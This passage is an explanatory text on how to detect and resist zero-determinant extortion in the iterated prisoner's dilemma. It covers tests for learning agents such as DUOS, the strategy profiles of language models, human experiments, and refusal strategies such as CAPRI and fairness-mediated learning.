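The next step is to have the agent play long matches against many different co-players and plot one point for each co-player, with the agent's average score on the horizontal axis and the co-player's on the vertical. For an extortioner, the points lie on a rising straight line through (1, 1) with a slope of 1/χ, which is flatter than the diagonal of equal scores.

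A straight-line relation between the players' payoffs is not enough to show that an agent extorts. In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2018) proved that a memory-one strategy can force such a relation either by being a ZD strategy or by cooperating with the same probability in every round, whatever happened before. Always-defect therefore produces a line through (1, 1) too, but that line slopes downward because the defector gains and the co-player loses as the co-player cooperates more.

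| Strategy | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|
| Extortion | Rising line through (1, 1), flatter than the diagonal |
| Tit-for-tat | Equal scores, on the diagonal |
| Generous ZD strategy | Rising line through (3, 3), with the agent level or behind |
| ZD-SET-2 | Horizontal line at a co-player score of 2 |
| Always defect | Falling line through (1, 1) |

This step also rules out the lapsing tit-for-tat player, which outscores a full cooperator but ties with tit-for-tat at 2.5 each, so its pairs of scores don't all lie on one line through (1, 1).

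The co-players need to differ in how much they cooperate. Against a group that mostly retaliates, nearly every point for Extort-2 would be at (1, 1). Fitting a line to all the points is also better than calculating a ratio for each match, because the ratio is unstable when both gains are close to zero.

### Step 5: Train a new learner against the frozen agent

Steps 2 to 4 show whether an agent's rule has the form of extortion, and this step tests whether the rule makes a co-player concede. The experimenter freezes the agent's policy and trains a new naive learner against it, repeating the training from several starting policies for the learner, including constant defection.

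If step 3 gave a χ of 2, the learner should end at about 2.25 points a round and the agent at 3.5. Against tit-for-tat or a generous strategy, a learner that finds the best reply also cooperates fully, but both players score 3. Against a constant defector it learns to defect, and both score 1. The final scores therefore distinguish extortion from other rules that encourage cooperation.

A learner's failure to concede is weaker evidence, because Chen and Zinger's guarantee applies only when the extortioner is exact and the learner can follow the true slope of its score. It helps to repeat the training with more games per update before concluding that the agent doesn't extort.

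### Step 6: Compare the adapting agent with a frozen copy

To distinguish a fixed extortioner from an opponent shaper, an experimenter can run the same learner from the same starting policy twice, once against the agent while it is free to adapt and once against a frozen copy. A fixed extortioner gets the same result in both runs. An opponent shaper may not, because it may depend on changing its policy as its co-player learns.

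"Frozen" must mean that the policy playing the game is fixed. DUOS, Lee and colleagues' method, uses two neural networks. One plays, and the other revises the first one's policy after every 20-round match. The second network receives only DUOS's own payoffs and record of play, including how often each outcome occurred and how often the co-player cooperated. Its weights stay fixed after training, but the policy it revises keeps changing.

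Lee and colleagues first let DUOS adapt to a naive learner for 50 matches. As a control, they reset the learner to the same starting policy and had it play against DUOS's final policy, which stayed fixed throughout.

| | DUOS adapts | DUOS's final policy held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's score in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's average score over 50 matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
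| Learner's average score over 50 matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

By the end, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds. When it used this final policy from the start, the learner cooperated little. The learner had therefore come to cooperate because of how DUOS changed its policy over time, which suggests opponent shaping.

The control covers only the final policy. DUOS might have used an extortionate rule earlier and moved towards defection once the learner was cooperating. M-FOS switches in this way. A fuller test would freeze the agent at several points during the encounter and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each frozen policy.

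### Check the floor and the ceiling

A fixed extortioner cannot hold a co-player below P in the long run, and under the standard payoffs its own score stays below 4.33. A result beyond either limit is evidence of something other than fixed extortion. Lu and colleagues apply the first limit to M-FOS.

DUOS went past both limits. The learner averaged 0.90 points over the 50 matches, less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. In the last match, DUOS scored 4.39 and the learner scored about 0.56, based on the two cooperation rates.

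These limits apply to long-run averages, but DUOS's matches lasted only 20 rounds. In a short match, an extortioner with a very small φ can defect in almost every round, so a cooperative co-player may average less than P. However, a naive learner would have little reason to cooperate with such a player over 20 rounds, so the frozen control makes this explanation unlikely for DUOS.

DUOS's other results are also evidence against fixed extortion. When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end, whereas two fixed extortioners would defect. However, DUOS's training had directly rewarded this cooperation.

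In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS came first with 2.18 points a round, although it scored less than its co-player in six of eight pairings. It lost those six by at most 0.27 points a round and beat the naive learner by 3.07. Even without the naive learner, DUOS would have had the highest average, at 1.93. A fixed extortioner would instead outscore many of its co-players but earn few points.

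### Short games and discounting

The tests so far assume long games. Ichinose and Masuda studied games that continue after each round with probability w. They found that an extortioner in such a game must defect in the first round and never cooperate after mutual defection. If the game is likely to end soon, only greedy extortion is possible:

| Chance of another round, w | Average number of rounds | Smallest possible χ |
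|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 6.00 |
| 0.50 or less | 2 or fewer | No extortionate strategy exists |

The four probabilities also change, to the values from Press and Dyson's recipe divided by w, so p1 can reach 1. With w = 0.9, χ = 2 and φ = 0.05, the strategy is (1, 0.61, 0.33, 0), with defection in the first round. Against a full cooperator, it defects at first, for three rounds on average if the game lasts long enough, and then cooperates until the game ends. Allowing for the chance that the game stops early, it still averages 3.5 to the co-player's 2.25.

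This extortioner would fail the quick screen because its p1 is 1. The uncorrected fit is also misleading, with a χ of 1.15 and an error below 0.001, which makes the agent look almost like tit-for-tat. To correct the fit, replace each estimated probability p with

w·p + (1 − w)·p0

where p0 is the agent's probability of cooperating in the first round. The corrected fit gives a χ of exactly 2.

In a fixed-length game of 30 rounds, Extort-2's expected scores can be up to 0.6 points a round off its line, so short matches produce scattered points in step 4. Averaging over many matches removes the effect of luck but not of the opening and ending. Short matches affect the probability estimates less, because the experimenter can pool each response across many matches with the same co-player. If the agent knows when the game will end, it is worth leaving out the last few rounds, because the agent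 may defect then for reasons unrelated to its usual rule.

### What published profiles of language models show

In research on language models, the best match for step 1 is *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). They calculated "strategic fingerprints", made up of the same four conditional probabilities, for models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models played the standard game against each other and against classic strategies. The chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%.

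They describe Claude 3 Haiku as the most forgiving model, likely to cooperate again both after a co-player exploited it and after it successfully defected. That suggests high values of p2 and p3, whereas an extortioner's p2 and p3 must add up to less than 1. Google's Gemini models retaliated, and they also exploited cooperative co-players, so they are more plausible candidates for extortion.

Another check compares the models' overall cooperation rates with the highest rate a fixed extortioner could reach. An extortioner cooperates most when its co-player always cooperates, in a share (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2) of rounds. Substituting the smallest possible χ for each ending probability gives the maximum rate.

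| Models and chance of ending | Extortioner's maximum | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 89% | 63% | 81% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 71% | 47% | 80% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 89% | 85% | 88% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 71% | 77% | 87% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | None exists | 2% | 96% | – |
| Three-company tournament, 10% | 89% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The older models are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In the three-company tournament, all three models cooperated too often to have been extorting everyone. No extortionate strategy exists when the game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, so Gemini's near-total defection under that condition wasn't extortion. Only the older Gemini model stayed well below the maximum in every tournament it played. But these cooperation rates are averages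 over all co-players, so they don't rule out a model that extorted only a few of them.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five open-weight models against extortionate and generous ZD strategies in 30-round games. One of their measures, p1 − p2, is how much less a model cooperates after its co-player exploits it than after mutual cooperation. This gap averaged 0.49 for three reasoning models and −0.07 for two instruction-tuned models. Extort-2's gap is 0.39 and tit-for-tat's is 1, but many non-extortionate rules also have a gap of about 0.4, so a test for extortion would also need p3 and p4.

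The reasoning models' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation for their defections. Jung and colleagues found that these models often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected on that basis. When they reminded one such model, Qwen3-8B, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the difference between its cooperation rates with generous and with extortionate co-players rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. A cooperation profile therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the test should use the prompt the model will have in practice.

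Other studies give partial evidence. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) ran language models against 240 classic strategies and described the models as nice, provocable and generous. "Nice" here means never defecting first, which implies a p1 near 1 and counts against extortion in long games. The models also adapted within a few rounds when a co-player switched strategy, so a single set of four probabilities may not describe them well. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but several strategies besides extortion could produce high scores in those games.

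### Decision table

The table below covers long games under the standard payoffs.

| Explanation | Probabilities and fit | Score plot | New learner against the frozen policy | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed extortion | p1 between 1/2 and 1, p2 + p3 below 1, p4 near 0; χ above 1 with a small error | Rising line through (1, 1), agent ahead | Concedes and scores between 1 and 3, while the agent scores above 3 | None |
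| Opponent shaping | Probabilities change as the co-player learns | May leave any single line; a co-player below 1 is a strong sign | Depends on when the policy was frozen | Often large |
| Plain defection | All four near 0; χ negative | Falling line through (1, 1) | Learns to defect; both score about 1 | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Close to (1, 0, 1, 0); χ near 1 with a small error | Equal scores | Learns to cooperate; both score about 3 | None |
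| Generosity (ZD) | p1 near 1 and p4 above 0; χ usually below 1 | Rising line through (3, 3), agent level or behind | Learns to cooperate; both score about 3 | None |

An agent can match more than one row, as M-FOS did when it extorted a co-player that always found the best reply. Opponent shaping can also lead to mutual cooperation, as it does between two LOLA agents. A large effect from freezing is therefore evidence of exploitation only if the agent also takes the larger share.

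## How a co-player can refuse extortion

A co-player who looks only at its own score ends up conceding to a fixed extortioner. Press and Dyson wrote that "only a player with a theory of mind about his opponent can do ..." Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, thinks other researchers have overlooked this line. A player with a theory of mind understands that the extortioner has its own aims and may change its strategy to pursue them. For this player, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game in which the extortion factor χ is the proposed split, and the co-player can reject it by withholding cooperation.

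### What refusal costs each side

A co-player who refuses Extort-2 outright, by always defecting, averages 1 point a round instead of 2.25, and Extort-2 averages 1 instead of 3.5. The co-player therefore loses 1.25 points a round, while Extort-2 loses 2.5. Partial refusal also lowers Extort-2's score by twice as much as the co-player's, because an extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always χ times the co-player's. The co-player loses less by refusing a greedier extortioner. At χ = 10, outright refusal lowers the co-player's average by only 0.31 points a round and the extortioner's by 3.13.

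If the extortioner never changes, the co-player never gets that money back. If refusal leads Extort-2 to split the gains equally, the co-player averages 3 points per round, 0.75 more than by conceding. The co-player loses 75 points over sixty rounds of refusal, so it needs 100 rounds of fair play afterwards to break even. If refusal has only an even chance of working, it needs 200 rounds to break even on average.

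The extortioner faces a similar choice. Compared with successful extortion, it earns 0.5 points less per round if it offers a fair split and 2.5 less if the co-player keeps refusing. It should offer the fair split unless it expects the co-player to give in first.

To gain from refusing, a player has to know both the extortioner's strategy and how the extortioner will react. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) defines theory of mind as knowing the other players' strategies and adjusting to them. A player with only that ability would still concede to a fixed extortioner, because conceding is the best reply.

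Constant defection is also a poor way to teach an extortioner that learns in small steps. An extortioner earns 1 against a constant defector whatever its χ. Lowering χ from 3 to 2 doesn't raise its payoff, so it has no incentive to continue towards a fair split. To change such a learner, a co-player has to cooperate more as χ falls.

### People who resisted

In 2014, Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people concede to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program that used a fixed ZD strategy. The game used the standard payoffs, and each point was worth 10 euro cents. The researchers did not tell the students that they were playing against a program or how long the game would last. The "ratio" below is χ for the extortionate programs. For the generous programs, it is the program's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff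 divided by the person's shortfall.

| Program | Ratio | People | Program's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 16 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 14 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 14 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 16 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 playing generous programs.

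Resisting reduced people's own earnings. Judging by their average earnings, people facing strong extortion made about 1.28 points a round, but would have made about 1.91 by cooperating fully. The program lost even more, since it would have made 3.73 had they done so. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a drop of 10 percentage points in a person's cooperation cost that person 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. They compare this to experiments in which people pay to punish others.

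Lack of time to discover that cooperating would earn them more points probably doesn't explain why people withheld cooperation from the extortionate programs. The generous programs were just as hard to figure out, yet people learned to cooperate with them, from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. The generous programs didn't offer larger rewards either, since moving from constant defection to full cooperation was worth 0.77 points a round with strong generosity and 0.91 with strong extortion. More than half the participants also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

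Reciprocity may explain part of the difference, even if people have no wish to punish. Across all four treatments, people cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Extortioners open with defection and defect more often, so someone who roughly copies their last move will cooperate with them less.

### People who gave in

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the game in the earlier experiment had been too short and that people's beliefs about their co-player mattered. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University to play against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from that experiment. The games lasted about 60 or about 500 rounds, and the researchers told half the students that they were playing a computer. Each combination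 of program, length and information had 32 students, whose earnings depended on their total points.

| Rounds | Told about the computer? | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortion | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generosity | Fell |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 60 | No | Generosity | No clear trend |

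In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of these long games, reports that students averaged 1.70 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. Extortion's advantage thus came partly from the generous program's losses. Students cooperated with the generous program in only 65% of rounds, and a strongly generous program takes most of the loss when cooperation is incomplete.

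### What explains the difference

With 60 rounds and no mention of a computer, generosity outscored extortion in both experiments. Students who weren't told they were playing a computer cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds, so extra time alone didn't make them give in. Telling students about the computer wasn't enough on its own to put extortion ahead either. To give in, students needed both a reason to tolerate the program's defections and enough rounds to learn that cooperating raised their own scores.

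Knowing about the computer seems to have made students less likely to answer defection with defection. In the long informed games, Xu and colleagues found that students cooperated 61% of the time after the extortioner defected and 78% after it cooperated. The gap was far wider in the 2014 experiment, though that figure combines extortionate and generous programs.

It is unclear why the information mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. But they told the informed students that they would face a "fixed computer program", which also implies that refusing cannot change how it plays. On Press and Dyson's account, that alone would be a reason to concede. The uninformed students heard only that they had a "fixed opponent", which could mean the same opponent throughout or one with an unchanging strategy. Wang and colleagues leave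 open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy in the same way. To answer this, an experiment would need to vary separately whether the co-player is human and whether its strategy can change.

Neither experiment could show refusal succeeding, because the programs' strategies were fixed. The same limitation applies to Pulcu's reanalysis of data from 50 people who made ultimatum offers to two computer responders. He concludes that people failed to escape extortion by the more selfish responder, but its acceptance rule was also fixed, so pressure could not have improved its terms.

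### When the extortioner is also a person

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Lutz Becks and Manfred Milinski paired 102 biology students with each other. The 51 pairs played 49 rounds, again at 10 cents a point, without being told how many rounds there would be. In 15 pairs, there was no prize for finishing ahead. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other. In the remaining 18, either player could win it.

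| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round, without the bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

The researchers identified nine players without a bonus who resembled generous strategists and 19 players with a bonus who resembled extortioners. The extortion-like players earned less than the generous ones from the game itself, because their co-players often retaliated, but they earned more once the bonus was included. Retaliation did not make the extortion-like players more cooperative. They reciprocated cooperation no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

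The size of the bonus probably explains their persistence. Spread over 49 rounds, €10 is about 20 cents a round, as much as the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Refusal could reduce what the extortioner earned from the game, but not the bonus, as long as the extortioner stayed 10% ahead.

This is weaker evidence for extortion as Press and Dyson define it, because Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the play did not strictly fit that definition. They also selected the extortion-like players partly for finishing at least 10% ahead, so it is no surprise that these players outscored their co-players.

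Unequal positions can have an effect similar to a bonus. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerges when players differ in strategic power. An extortioner may also do better if the co-player can see what it is offering. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, players in an asymmetric game sometimes saw the other side's probability of cooperating and sometimes saw only the resulting moves. Extortioners who cooperated often enough drew more cooperation when the probability was visible. The paper interprets that probability as an offer in an ultimatum game.

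### Strategies that make fairness pay

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the situation that Press and Dyson studied by fixing the co-player's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust χ to raise its own score. They call the co-player's strategy "unbending" if raising χ always lowers the extortioner's score and changing φ, the other parameter of the extortioner's strategy, has no effect on that score. Against an unbending strategy, the extortioner does best by lowering χ to 1, which gives both players the same score.

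ZD-GTFT-2, the generous strategy from earlier sections, is unbending. Let x be the extortioner's score and y ZD-GTFT-2's. The two strategies impose

x − 1 = χ(y − 1)

y = 2x − 3

and solving these equations gives

x = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)

y = (2χ + 1)/(2χ − 1)

Both scores fall as χ rises, because a larger χ moves the point where the two lines cross further down ZD-GTFT-2's line, away from mutual cooperation. The next table compares the extortioner's scores against three fixed co-players. PSO Gambler is a memory-one strategy, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), found by particle swarm optimisation, a computer search method.

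| χ | Against a full cooperator | Against ZD-GTFT-2 | Against PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.84 |

An extortioner earns more by raising χ against a full cooperator, but less by raising it against the other two. Against ZD-GTFT-2, an extortioner that lowers χ from 3 to 2 gains 0.13 points a round, and the gain from each further reduction grows as it approaches a fair split. Even a learner that takes small steps therefore has a reason to keep lowering χ.

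Every ZD strategy in the family described earlier is unbending if its baseline lies above P, which makes it more generous than an extortioner. Chen and Fu also found unbending strategies outside this family. Many of them, like PSO Gambler, always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after a round in which they defected and the co-player cooperated.

Those two responses alone are not sufficient. Win-stay-lose-shift has both, yet under the standard payoffs an extortioner's score against it rises from 2.25 at χ = 2 towards 2.67 as χ grows. Win-stay-lose-shift becomes unbending only if alternating exploitation yields less than mutual defection (T + S < 2P), and in such games it outscores every extortioner. Tit-for-tat is a borderline case. It holds the extortioner to 1 point at every χ above 1 and cooperates fully only at χ = 1, so the extortioner gains nothing by lowering χ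 gradually until it reaches 1.

An adapting player may consider strategies other than extortion, so Chen and Fu simulated a learner that could choose any probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated and any probability after the co-player defected. They used a donation game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the co-player 4. Against unbending ZD strategies, the learner reached full cooperation from every starting point. Against some strategies of PSO Gambler's type, it could end in constant defection, depending on where it started.

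Chen and Fu then let both sides learn. An unbending player could learn quickly and still bring about fairness, provided it stayed somewhat unbending. But if it learns only from its own reward while the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed, it concedes, as in the situation Press and Dyson described. They also caution that people may fail to recognise extortion in time, or may stop resisting because conceding gives them a higher payoff.

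Unbending players can also help others. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), the long-run share of PSO Gamblers in a spatially structured population stayed almost constant as extortioners raised χ. The PSO Gamblers made cooperation more resilient, even though the population included unconditional cooperators, whom extortioners exploit easily.

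### Friendly rivals

ZD-GTFT-2 makes a fair split attractive, but it scores lower than any extortioner that refuses to offer one. A friendly rival is a strategy that never scores lower than its co-player and cooperates fully with copies of itself. Tit-for-tat meets both conditions if nobody makes mistakes, but when mistakes are possible, no strategy that remembers only one round meets both.

Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, describe a friendly rival called CAPRI, after the initials of its five rules. The two-player version remembers three rounds:

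- **Cooperate** after mutual cooperation.
- **Accept** punishment by cooperating, if it has defected at least as often as the co-player since they last both cooperated.
- **Punish** by defecting, if the co-player has defected more often since then.
- **Recover** by cooperating, if neither player remembers mutual cooperation but exactly one of them cooperated in the last round.
- **In** all other cases, defect.

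The first three rules apply only while the players' numbers of defections in the last three rounds differ by at most one. Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, that player cooperates and the other defects. Over these two rounds, each player scores 5 once and 0 once. Each has now defected once, so both return to cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating.

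When mistakes are rare, two CAPRI players cooperate nearly all the time, because a single accidental cooperation can end mutual defection but a single mistake cannot end their cooperation.

No co-player can earn more than R against a friendly rival in the long run. The co-player cannot outscore the friendly rival, and their two scores cannot add up to more than 2R, so the co-player's score is at most R. Full cooperation earns R, so it is a best reply.

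A friendly rival and a committed extortioner both score 1 point a round, as tit-for-tat and Extort-2 do, because neither can score less than the other. An extortioner that reconsiders its whole strategy could discover that cooperation earns 3, but one that only lowers χ a little at a time would score no better until it reached a fair split.

A learning agent is unlikely to find a friendly-rival strategy by chance. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, calculate that friendly rivals make up about one in 8,000 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory and one in 2.6 million with three. They stayed rare in simulated populations where everyone played everyone else, but became dominant when the population was split into small groups whose members played each other and sometimes copied outsiders. Friendly rivals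 do well under these conditions because they don't fall behind other members of their group and they also cooperate, which helps in competition between groups.

### Learning rules that value fairness

A learner's objective can also lead it to refuse extortion. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule called fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). At each step, the learner considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if its own score would rise. At some steps, an FMTL learner adopts it if the two players' combined score would rise, and at others if the gap between their scores would shrink. The larger the current gap, the more likely the learner is to judge the new strategy by whether it shrinks the gap.

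McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 random starting pairs in a donation game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of them used FMTL instead, most pairs ended up cooperating.

When both players start by defecting, their scores are equal, so the FMTL learner works mainly to raise the combined score and begins to cooperate occasionally. It loses points at first. If the selfish learner takes advantage, the gap between their scores grows and the FMTL learner gives more weight to closing it. Its cooperation comes to depend on the selfish learner's, until the selfish learner does best by cooperating too.

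The rule needs to include both the combined score and fairness. A learner that optimized only for the combined score cooperated unconditionally and was easy to exploit. One that optimized only for fairness kept the scores equal but low. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as selfishness alone.

FMTL is at a disadvantage in the short run. When McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules compete, selfish learning won if they judged each rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps. If they judged the rules after about 60 steps, FMTL could take over a population from a very small initial share.

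FMTL also resembles how people behaved in the 2014 experiment. McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed the two strong treatments, in which people began by cooperating about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, cooperation had reached 85% with the generous program but only 33% with the extortioner. A simulated selfish learner learned to cooperate fully with both programs, whereas an FMTL learner withheld cooperation from the extortioner.

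The simulated co-players were selfish learners, not agents trained to exploit how FMTL updates, so these results don't show that FMTL can withstand a trained opponent shaper. FMTL also requires calculating how a possible change in its strategy would affect both players' scores, and an agent that observes only its own rewards could not do that directly.

Another possible defence is to respond less strongly to rewards. An extortioner works by rewarding concessions, so a less sensitive learner should be harder to lead, though it would also be slower to find a good reply to a harmless co-player. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models how the precision with which learners follow their gains evolves. According to the Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage*, high sensitivity to gains does not always lead to the best outcome.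 AlphaGalileo's *When ‘sloppy’ decisions are actually smart* explains that more and less sensitive learners can coexist in coordination games.

### Choosing between concession and refusal

An agent that learns only from its own reward can be extorted, including a language model that adapts in context while its weights stay fixed. Refusing lowers an agent's payoff if the extortioner never changes. The next table shows this loss against Extort-2. The last column shows how likely Extort-2 must be to switch to a fair split for refusing and conceding to have the same expected payoff, in a game long enough that the rounds before the switch don't matter.

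| Response to Extort-2 | Score if Extort-2 never changes | Loss compared with conceding | Break-even chance of a fair split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 2.25 | – | – |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 44% |
| PSO Gambler | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat or a friendly rival | 1.00 | 1.25 | 63% |

Of these ways to refuse, ZD-GTFT-2 sacrifices the least payoff, and it also gives a gradual learner a reason to improve its offer. However, constant defectors can exploit it. The case for refusing is stronger against greedier extortioners. At χ = 10, refusing with ZD-GTFT-2 has a higher expected payoff than giving in if the chance of a fair split is above 11%.

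The chance of a fair split depends partly on what the extortioner expects. If it has learned that co-players give up after 60 rounds, it can wait them out. Refusal is more persuasive if the co-player can't easily abandon it, for example because its developers have fixed its strategy or trained it to value fairness. The developers could also train the co-player against exploitative players, as Lee and colleagues did by including near-constant defectors in DUOS's training. This training helps only if the reward covers a long enough period for refusal to earn more than giving in.

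Who benefits from refusal also depends on how the extortioner learns. An opponent shaper such as M-FOS updates its network so rarely that it may be playing someone else by the time refusal changes its strategy. In that case, the co-player who refused gave up payoff, and later co-players get the better terms.

Leaving avoids this problem because it works even if the extortioner never changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that people facing a fixed extortioner cannot avoid extortion unless they can leave the game. A co-player who leaves Extort-2 for a fully cooperative partner gains 0.75 points a round compared with conceding. Becks and Milinski's participants could not leave, but were asked afterwards how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners rated generous players 2.0 on average, and rated extortion-like players 5.1 where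 only one player could win the bonus.
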